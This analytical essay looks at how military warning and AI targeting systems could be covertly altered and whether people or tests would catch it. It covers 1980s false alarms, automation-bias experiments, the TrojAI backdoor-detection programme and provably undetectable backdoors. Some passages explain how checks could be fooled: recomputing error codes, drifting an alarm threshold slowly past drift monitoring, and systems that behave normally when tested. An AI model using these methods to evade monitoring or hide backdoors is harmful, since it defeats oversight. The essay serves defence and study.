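The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds and registered on the satellite as the heat of rocket motors. The designers had tried to prevent this. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that Oko satellites had a long orbit that took them nearly a tenth of the way to the moon. From there they viewed the American missile fields at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. At that angle, light reflected from clouds or snow had to pass through much more of the atmosphere, which made false alarms less likely but evidently did not rule them out.

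### Which checks could an adversary have reached?

An adversary could most easily have defeated the check for implausible details. In June 1980 the reported number of missiles kept changing, and 220 had supposedly landed without destroying anything. In 1983 the system reported only five missiles. An adversary would presumably show a more believable attack, like the one in the November 1979 test scenario, though nobody meant that one to deceive. Someone with access to a warning centre might not need to invent an attack, because these centres already use simulated ones for tests and exercises.

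Comparing the displays at different command posts exposed the faulty chip because it sent different random numbers to each post. An adversary who altered the data before NORAD distributed it could have sent every post the same false attack. Similarly, checking with a second person by telephone helps only if that person can see something the adversary has not altered. When SAC called NORAD on 3 June, the officer there had a correct display, but the previous November the false attack had reached both SAC and NORAD.

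The error-checking code that NORAD added to its messages after June would also offer little protection against sabotage. The code, a cyclic redundancy check, is a short number calculated from the message. It reveals random damage very well, but a saboteur who changes the message can calculate a new code to match.

The direct sensor data would have been much harder to falsify, since an adversary would have had to reach both the radars and the satellites or their ground stations. The false signals would also have had to match, so that a missile detected rising by the satellites appeared on radar minutes later, on a consistent path. But false data did enter through both kinds of sensor by accident. The US Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980) describes a test on 5 March 1980 in which a west-coast radar's computer treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. The next day,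 test data entered the system as real during a test that involved a satellite station. NORAD recognised the radar error immediately, and the two mistakes were unrelated. These accidents make a coordinated deception of both sensors conceivable, but do not show that anyone could carry one out.

An altered fusion model could report a missile that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected. In 1980, SAC could compare NORAD's analysis with data from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. After June, SAC's duty officer had orders to make this comparison under most conditions before alerting the bombers. A modern centre would keep this protection only if its officers could still see the separate sensor data and had time to look at it. The fused product that the Defense Innovation Unit wants could still show that data, but fusion makes it easier to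 leave out.

Waiting to see whether missiles land is the one check that an adversary cannot falsify. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he realised only after 23 minutes that nothing had happened. Twenty-three minutes is most of an intercontinental missile's flight time, so anyone who waits that long gives up most of the time available to respond.

Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack if "stray and erroneous data" had come before it. They noted that confusion continued on 3 June even after the officers knew the data was wrong. An adversary might therefore plant a false alarm without expecting anyone to believe it, because a crew busy tracing a fault might react more slowly to a real attack.

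### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with the help of a chatbot. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story rests on four unnamed sources. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN and so do not independently confirm it. US Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The coverage describes a mistake, and none of it suggests tampering.

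According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the incident took place during the war with Iran. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* says it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

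The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation, and discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the material. They called the operation off, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*.

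One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The second claim is a judgement about what might have followed, which outsiders cannot test. CNN could not establish what the cargo was and did not say where the ship was going, although The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* gives Iran as the destination.

If the account is accurate, the false answer became more convincing at each step, although nobody added any evidence. A single model had interpreted both the public and the secret sources, but its answer could look as if two separate kinds of evidence supported it. The standard format then made the answer look like any other intelligence report. Military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable, as Ynet points out. By the time aircraft took off, the planners may have been relying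 on one unchecked answer without knowing it.

The base-rate problem applies here too. Very few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so most of the alarms from even a fairly accurate model screening many manifests would be false. Such an alarm should first prompt a second look at the evidence, but in this case that came almost last. Lack of time is unlikely to be the reason, since a ship moves slowly, whereas a missile crew has only minutes. The warning centres of 1980 had direct sensor data alongside the processed picture, and a set procedure for questioning that picture. The coverage of the ship mentions no equivalent step between the analyst's report and the preparations to board.

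A deliberate deception could have followed the same path, and the check that stopped this operation might have missed it. The officials presumably found the error by comparing the report with the intelligence behind it. If an adversary had forged the manifest or planted false messages for American intelligence to intercept, the chatbot could have summarised them accurately, and officials who checked the originals would have found that they supported the report.

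## Would the people using the system notice?

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, and Stanislav Petrov rejected the Soviet warning of 1983. Both cases support the common argument that tampering matters little as long as a person makes the final decision. Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that a human in the loop had saved humanity in 1983. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* is more sceptical, because AI is taking over sensing, targeting and parts of human judgement.

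A person can catch a manipulated assessment only if evidence against it reaches them and they act on that evidence:

P(caught) = P(contrary evidence arrives) × P(person acts on it)

If contrary evidence reaches officers in 30% of cases and they act on it 90% of the time, they catch only 27% of manipulations. Most experiments measure only how often people act on the evidence, because the researchers give it to every participant.

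### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A planted false alarm would exploit errors of commission, and hiding a real attack would exploit errors of omission. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative, often after seeing the machine make mistakes. This aversion could protect a crew from an altered system, but it would also make them ignore good warnings from an intact one.

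*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

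This suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people too trusting, but a changed answer is weak evidence of bias here. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by following advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. These figures are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets' military and AI training may explain the gap, but the study cannot confirm this. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77%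 in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, and the adjustment may not fully account for that.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust of the AI. Judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right, so they had no reason to change it.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Relying more on a tested system is sensible if nobody has tampered with it, but a covertly altered system would come with the same assurance, which would make its wrong advice more persuasive.

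### Experiments with military personnel and experts

Other studies have found more scepticism than automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real military targeting system. They tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers rather than the system. The difference was largest for strikes that would cause a lot of collateral damage.

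Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, found similar caution among American national security experts, who were less likely to take military action if AI rather than people had analysed the intelligence. Such caution would make a planted false alarm less dangerous, but it could also slow a force's response to a real attack that an AI system had detected.

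Whether users notice may also depend on how much authority the AI has. The VCU Wilder School describes two large simulations in which the political scientist Christopher Whyte tested military and policy professionals. They hesitated and asked for more intelligence when an AI system could make decisions itself, but behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI when it was only a tactical aid. Most current systems are aids, so their users may not feel uneasy enough to look for more evidence.

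In Australian experiments from 2024, participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the objects. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues found that the labels made no significant difference, at least in straightforward scenes where people were confident in what they saw (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*).

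These studies are good evidence that people don't simply approve whatever a machine recommends, but much weaker evidence that they would notice tampering. *Black Box Warfare* compared reactions to human and machine advice and did not test whether people can recognise a corrupted recommendation. In the aircraft test, participants saw the aircraft and made their own judgement before they received advice. An air-defence officer often sees the machine's label first and may never see the aircraft.

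People also seem to rely more on advice when they find a task difficult. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three online experiments in which harder tasks made people rely more on algorithms relative to the opinions of others. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that difficulty makes any advice more attractive. In their harder rounds, people changed their answers 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice and 4.1 points more often after human advice.

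### When no alarm sounds

The West Point experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants could change their answer only after receiving advice. A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did test them. Students flew a simulated aircraft with the same instruments, and some also had a computer that monitored those instruments. The computer was highly reliable but failed to report a few events. Students who had it noticed only 59% of those events, while those without it noticed 97%.

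The study tested students rather than trained crews, but its result is closer to the problem of a hidden attack than the newer military studies are. It suggests that a good monitoring system can make people less likely to notice what it misses. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem in targeting, where software can narrow the options before the commander knows there was a choice. Even a sceptical commander would not see what it had left out. This differs from ordinary automation bias, in which the commander sees several options but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends.

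Even without a machine, people miss a target more often when it appears rarely, a tendency called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools, much as baggage screeners search for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Professionals also show the effect. In a 2013 study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 12% of breast cancers when half the cases were cancerous, but 30% in normal screening, where cancer is rare.

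People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting something they hardly ever see. The cry-wolf effect also makes people respond less, but it requires false alarms, while low prevalence can have this effect even on a watch where nothing happens. Attacks are far rarer than 1 in 100 radar tracks. If tampering has lowered an attack's score, the officer who should catch the error may also have become less ready to see an attack.

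### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Nobody had tampered with the system. The cases show that people operating a weapon can rely on a wrong classification even when lives are at stake.

On the night of 22 to 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British defence ministry's 2004 accident summary, the classification rules were too broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world. The Tornado also failed to answer an electronic challenge, and a reply should have identified it as friendly. The Patriot crew saw a symbol on a screen that appeared to be coming towards them.

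The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat, with little on false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

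On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre's *Army of None* describes how a ballistic missile that did not exist appeared on the display. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without intending to fire yet, but misunderstood what the order would do. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, which began with an error in an automated aid and became more likely because crews used automatic settings by default. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that crews had learned to trust the software. Relying on it made sense against a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. But in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine ballistic missile engagements,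 so the software was likely to misclassify a friendly aircraft eventually, even if such errors were very rare.

Reliance on a machine can therefore come from an organisation's policy as much as from an operator's bias. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about Lavender, Israel's system for identifying suspected fighters. They think its use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept, and that early reports suggesting operators had only seconds to approve each target were probably incorrect. If an adversary changes the outputs of a system that operators have orders to trust, training those operators to be sceptical may not help much.

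Distrusting a system can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that accurate data was available on the ship but people under extreme stress misread it. The system's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending and transmitting a military one.

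### Why tampering is harder to notice than a fault

A random fault often produces nonsense, as the faulty chip did in June 1980, but an adversary can choose a plausible error, such as reporting an airliner where airliners usually fly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that operators are more likely to accept an output that matches their expectations, so an adversary may do best to choose an error that confirms what the operators already believe.

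The system's good record also makes its error more convincing. Suppose an officer and a system each label an aircraft as friendly or hostile. The system is right with probability r, the officer with probability h, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, then:

odds that the system is right = r(1 − h) / ((1 − r)h)

If the system is right 99% of the time and the officer 90%, the odds are 11 to 1 in the system's favour when they disagree. If the officer also thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has made the system mislabel this aircraft, the odds are still more than 5 to 1. An officer who accepts the system's label may therefore be reasoning well from the available record, even though that record is weak evidence about an aircraft that an adversary has picked.

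Good performance also makes people check less. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to watch for failures in an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks. The volunteers noticed 82% of the monitor's failures when its reliability varied over time, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. A later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera also found more automation bias when a system's accuracy was constant than when it varied.

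Finally, the evidence that would expose the error may pass through the same altered system, as with the fused display described earlier. An officer who doubts a label and checks the track's history on that display may find only data that appears to support the wrong label.

Some kinds of output are also easier to check than others. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, that when a model identifies a tank, people can look at the sensor data and see whether it is right. When a model assesses an enemy's intentions, they often have nothing to compare the answer with, so their trust depends mostly on how well it fits their experience. This would help an adversary whose attack looks like a familiar exercise, as Egypt's did in 1973.

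### What helps people judge better

People have some advantages over the software. They can seek information the software never received, for example by calling the aircraft or another base. They can also notice that an event makes no strategic sense, as Petrov did when the Soviet warning system reported only five missiles. An adversary with a copy of the model can test an attack on it thousands of times, but cannot do that with the officer on duty.

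Training can make people check more. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, participants who had experienced failures of a diagnostic aid during training later checked more of its underlying data, but this did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people missed fewer rare targets after short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback. Air-defence crews could practise on simulated attacks in the same way, though they would also report more false alarms.

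Displaying the system's uncertainty can also help. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested 30 flying instructors with an aid that gave advice about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse a response that was not working. Such a display helps when it shows that the system is uncertain, but an altered model can be wrong with high confidence, and the display would then make the error more persuasive.

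Explanations can also make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at recognising when it is wrong, especially if the altered model writes the explanation. In *Black Box Warfare*, extra information about the recommendations made participants less averse to the system, and Shereshevsky reports that the gap between human and machine advice disappeared. *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, APH Networks' repost of a Computerworld report, describes an experiment in which people evaluating proposals for innovations were more likely to accept a wrong AI decision if the model explained it. The task was civilian and the report is second-hand, but the two results are compatible.

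Access to the underlying data is more promising. In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman used a simple simulation in which participants matched artillery units to enemy targets. One version of the software only organised the information, while others recommended what to do. When software that was highly reliable overall made an error, recommendations harmed people's decisions more than organised information did. This fits a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, which concluded that the most effective designs encourage people to question an output and verify it independently.

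A crew would struggle to find time to check every track. Spending one minute on each of 10,000 tracks a day would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The crew could check only the tracks the system rates as dangerous, but they would miss any attack it had rated as harmless. If they checked a random 1% of all tracks, they would have a 1% chance of looking at any particular hidden aircraft. They would also need to keep the skill to interpret raw data, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways fear people will lose if they routinely defer to AI.

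A force can find out how well its crews cope by testing them with the system, including when the system is wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* recommends this because average scores can hide rare but catastrophic failures. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods tested 450 nursing students and 12 nurses this way in a 2025 study, asking them to recognise patients at risk of an emergency. Accurate AI predictions improved their judgement, but misleading ones made it worse than it was without AI.

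## Can a hidden alteration be found?

People who see only what an altered system shows them have little chance of catching it, so a force would do better to find the alteration before it relies on the system. The usual check is to run the model on many inputs with known answers. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent, randomly drawn tests is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 such tests without a failure, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 3 inputs in 10,000.

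That confidence applies only to inputs like those they tested. The testers would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-million trigger described earlier, and would need 3 million tests for a 95% chance of including it. They would also have to distinguish the backdoor's errors from ordinary ones. In 3 million tests, a model that is right 99% of the time makes about 30,000 ordinary errors, and the backdoor would add about three.

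Testers could instead paste possible triggers onto the test images, but there are too many to try. A block of four by four black or white pixels can form 65,536 patterns, and it fits in about 64,000 positions in an image 256 pixels wide and high. Trying all 4 billion combinations on a single image would take seven weeks at 1,000 per second, and the search would miss any other kind of trigger, such as a T-shirt or a phrase.

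Researchers have therefore looked for ways to examine the model itself. The best-documented effort is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis examines a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, without running it. A backdoor has to change some of these weights. For example, if a classifier labels every image that carries the trigger as "airliner", that class has to accept a much wider range of images than the others. A TrojAI team from the University of California San Diego found that, in most common types of network, this produces unusually large positive weights leading to the target class in the last layer.

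Most versions of the method start with a collection of reference models, some clean and some with backdoors that the researchers planted. The researchers reduce each model to a list of features, such as the average, spread and extremes of the weights in every layer, or use all the weights. They may first subtract the weights of a known clean model so that only the differences remain. They then train a simple classifier to separate the clean models from the altered ones, and use it to estimate the probability that somebody has altered the suspect model.

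The units within a layer have no fixed order, so two networks can perform exactly the same calculation with their weights in different places. Comparing the thousandth weight of each may therefore be meaningless. Sorting the weights by size solves much of this problem. With networks trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, sorting raised one detector's AUC (the chance that it scores a randomly chosen altered model higher than a randomly chosen clean one) from 0.54 to 0.87. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

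*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) explains that the method is fast once the detector exists and requires no knowledge of the trigger. But in TrojAI, a detector of this linear type scored 0.96 on one set of object-detection models and only 0.52 on a later set. The method also works less well on large models, where a small change is easier to hide. Reese and colleagues add that a backdoor is harder to find when a large network performs a simple task, because many of its weights are not needed for that task. A large commercial model used only to sort aircraft into friendly and hostile might be such a case.

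### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. It uses much the same mathematics as an adversarial example, but looks for one pattern that works on many inputs. In a common version, the software combines an image x with a pattern p:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The mask m sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. For a chosen label y*, the software looks for the m and p that minimise:

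average error of f(x′) when the answer should be y* + λ‖m‖

The first term is small if the pattern makes the model give the label y* to every image. The second is small if the pattern covers little of the image, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The software starts with a random pattern and calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the result. It changes the pixels accordingly, repeats this many times, and then does the same for every other label. If the model needs a pattern covering a quarter of the image to answer "bomber", "drone" or "missile", but only 30 pixels to answer "airliner", that difference suggests a backdoor. The testers can paste the 30 pixels onto new images and see whether the label changes, which is more convincing evidence than a probability calculated from the weights.

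The search relies on the trigger being small and looking much the same each time. It may miss a trigger that differs from image to image, and it would not find one that is a condition, such as a large number of hostile tracks. It also takes a lot of computing. If a backdoor turns only one particular label into another, a model with 100 labels has 9,900 possible pairs to search.

### How well TrojAI's detectors worked

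TrojAI began in 2020 and ran as a series of competition rounds. NIST, the American standards institute, trained clean and altered models and released some of them for practice. One practice set contained 288 networks that recognise road signs, half of them with backdoors. NIST kept the test models on its own servers, where teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours. Because the teams saw their scores, they could gradually tune a detector to the test models, so NIST held back a third set of models to check for this. Some later rounds provided only one clean and one altered model for practice.

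Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful method, especially on larger models. Reese and colleagues list results for 17 rounds. A Purdue University team achieved an AUC between 0.90 and 1.00 in all 12 rounds where its results appear. Other teams sometimes did much worse, scoring as low as 0.61. The list includes only rounds in which the method gave acceptable results, so it probably overstates the method's performance somewhat.

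A detector with an AUC of 0.92 can also give mostly false warnings when backdoors are rare. If the scores of clean and altered models follow bell curves of equal width, it can catch about 84% of altered models while wrongly flagging 16% of clean ones. In the road-sign set, where half the models had backdoors, 84% of its warnings would be correct. If only one in 100 of the models a force buys has a backdoor, about 5% of warnings would be correct. A warning would then justify examining the model more closely, but hardly rejecting an expensive one.

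Several detectors reached an AUC of 1.00 in a round on language models. Yet the same report calls large language models a security crisis, partly because they accept so many possible inputs that existing detection methods become impractical. The conditions of that round explain much of the gap between the result and the warning. NIST made the models by fine-tuning published ones, and detection is much easier when a detector can compare a model with its original. NIST also used only triggers that worked more than 95% of the time, and the programme largely left out models with more than seven billion parameters. A force that buys a commercial model may have no clean original to compare it with, and a comparison with the published model would not reveal a backdoor that was already there.

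The testers later ran the four best detectors from that round on 12 language models with less reliable triggers. The detectors' scores varied widely, and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, less reliable triggers typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that an adversary could make a backdoor harder to find by using a trigger that occasionally fails. This might suit someone who plants hundreds of false reports and needs only a few to succeed, but it would be much less attractive to someone who has to hide one particular bomber.

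TrojAI also examined how to repair an altered model. Each repair's score was the share of the trigger's success rate that it removed, times the share of ordinary performance that the model kept, so a perfect repair scores 1. One method for image classifiers scored above 0.9, but the best score for language models on a leaderboard from late 2024 was 0.52. The report concludes that defenders still cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean.

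### Natural trojans

The detectors wrongly flagged some clean models as altered. In nine of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In some rounds, the misjudged models were more often ones that had been strongly trained to resist adversarial examples. Protecting a model against evasion may therefore make it harder to check for backdoors.

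One possible reason for the false warnings is that a model can learn a misleading shortcut from ordinary data. TrojAI calls such a shortcut a natural trojan. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies facilities in aerial images. If most of the schools in its training data have a football pitch and few military bases do, the model may mistake a base with a pitch for a school. An adversary who discovered this could disguise a base by building a pitch on it.

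The testers looked for such weaknesses in a model that was trained on a public collection of more than a million satellite images and identified 67% of facilities correctly. Its error rate for military facilities differed sharply between images taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and those taken at other times. The testers did not establish why. An adversary who knew of such a pattern might time equipment movements to exploit it, without altering the model or its data.

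In a separate test on road signs, patches designed to exploit natural weaknesses worked less reliably than planted triggers, which almost always worked. Natural trojans are therefore less useful to an attacker, but they are also harder to investigate because there is no intruder or altered file to find. A force that wants to prevent misses has to fix both kinds of weakness.

### The wider research and a test on military vehicles

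The programme's hidden test models made it stricter than much of the academic research. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs). Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a harder collection with 1,000 kinds of object.

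Most of these tests used simple, visible triggers and mislabelled training data. They almost never included an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it, as a foreign intelligence service presumably would. Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with a selection of the defences. Some performed substantially worse on harder images and against stealthier attacks than published claims suggested.

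Nearly 60% of the defences examine a model only after training, which the reviewers consider a worst case for the defender. Papers also rarely report how much time or memory a defence needs. An extra minute of computing would hardly matter for an intelligence report, but it would use up most of the 90 seconds available in the earlier missile example.

In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested data poisoning on an object detector for military vehicles. Suitable military data was scarce, so they built their own small image collection. They planted visible patches in the detector's training images. The attack worked only when they poisoned a substantial portion of the data, so they questioned how practical it would be.

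This seems to conflict with the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, however much clean text it was trained on. But even a modest number of poisoned images is a large share of a small collection. For example, 250 images would be 25% of a collection of 1,000. The Dutch experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the number or the share of poisoned images matters for a military object detector.

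Existing tools, including some designed to spot defects in factory products, performed poorly at finding the poisoned images. Liezenga and colleagues developed an alternative based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Once trained on ordinary images, it reconstructs ordinary content well but tends to make larger errors on an unfamiliar patch. The software measures these errors in separate slices of each image and flags those that stand out.

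The method did better than the existing tools and needed less time and memory. It needs only the images, so a force could check a dataset before training a model on it. The researchers call the results promising but say a proper evaluation would require larger and more representative military datasets. The method would probably miss a trigger that looks like normal equipment, and it could not find a change made directly to the model's weights.

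### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

All these methods look for traces of a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier for a customer can plant a backdoor that no practical method can find. The supplier keeps a secret key that can change the classifier's answers.

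Their first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can create but that software can check. Let h(x) be the honest classifier's answer, either +1 or −1. The supplier delivers this instead:

h′(x) = −h(x) if x contains a valid signature

h′(x) = h(x) otherwise

The signature can be encoded in tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers. To find any input on which the two classifiers differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. Cryptographers believe this would take impossibly long, so running more tests would not help. Even someone who has seen the backdoor used many times could not create a new input that activates it. But this proof assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. A tester who can look inside the model might find the part that checks signatures.

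The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and training data. One version uses random Fourier features, a method that chooses many waves at random and learns how to combine them into an answer. The supplier runs the method correctly on the genuine data but makes the choice of waves slightly less random, so that the waves share a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction shifts nearly every wave by half a cycle, which flips the wave's sign and so reverses the answer.

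Telling these waves from truly random ones would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Nobody has proved that this problem is hard, but an efficient solution would also solve certain lattice problems that cryptographers consider too hard to solve efficiently. A similar construction for simple neural networks with one hidden layer relies on a different assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues' second result covers only two simple kinds of model, so their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions is too broad a description of it. The result does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor in the same way in a modern radar classifier or a large language model, or that ordinary backdoors, like those in TrojAI, are undetectable. The supplier must also control the training or be able to edit the model, which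 an adversary who can only poison public data cannot do.

Triggering such a backdoor through a sensor would also be difficult. A signature fails if a single bit is wrong, and noise changes many bits in a radar echo or camera image. A text document or data-link message could carry a signature much more easily than paint on a bomber.

The defender also has options that do not depend on detection. If the supplier provides only computing power, the defender can supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the training correctly. This takes considerably more computing, and it does not help when the defender also depends on the supplier's expertise. Adding noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are. Further training is another option, but the signature backdoor can survive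 it.

In 2025 Goldwasser and other colleagues narrowed the problem by showing how to remove backdoors without having to detect them, provided that the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns. It is unclear whether the correct answers follow such patterns when the task is to tell a bomber from an airliner.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training data. The model has to learn the trigger rule from examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant. Experiments on four language models supported this. The defender's reconstruction of the rule improved as the attack became more successful, and both stayed at chance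 when the rule was too hard to learn.

This would help investigators after an attack, when they may have examples of the trigger. They usually have none before the first attack, and Kaneko states that the result does not cover detecting whether a backdoor exists. The result also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, as a team led by Andis Draguns did with a language model in 2024.

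### Protecting a system in service

Because no inspection can rule out a hidden alteration, Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine several safeguards, including provenance checks, filters on incoming data and continuous monitoring. Some of these can detect alterations, while others limit the damage from undetected ones.

Digital signatures can reveal unauthorized changes to models, sensor data and settings. If an intruder without the signing key replaces a model or raises an alarm threshold, a computer that checks signatures every time it loads a file will reject the altered file. But it will accept a model that already contained a backdoor when the supplier signed it.

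Crews can also feed inputs with known answers into the live system. This would reveal a filter that has started to suppress all slow drones, if the inputs include some. If a system distinguishes 12 kinds of aircraft, 20 test inputs spread evenly would include only one or two of each, so a good test needs many more. Even then, the test would miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the inputs.

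An altered system might also detect that it is being tested and behave normally. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, as American regulators disclosed in 2015. Test inputs should therefore look like real ones, but that makes them more dangerous if they reach live systems. NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 came from a test scenario that appeared on live screens.

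Drift monitoring compares a system's current inputs and outputs with its past behaviour. It would quickly catch the sudden rise in the alarm threshold described earlier, which almost eliminated false alarms. The intruder could instead raise the threshold so slowly that the daily count of about 230 false alarms falls by one each week. Each day's count would then be only about two below the previous month's average, well within the usual variation of 15. After a year of this, the system would still detect about 82% of attacks, compared with 84% at the start. Drift monitoring therefore makes this kind of tampering much less useful, even when the tampering goes undetected. But in peacetime it would miss an alteration that lowers only the scores of real attacks.

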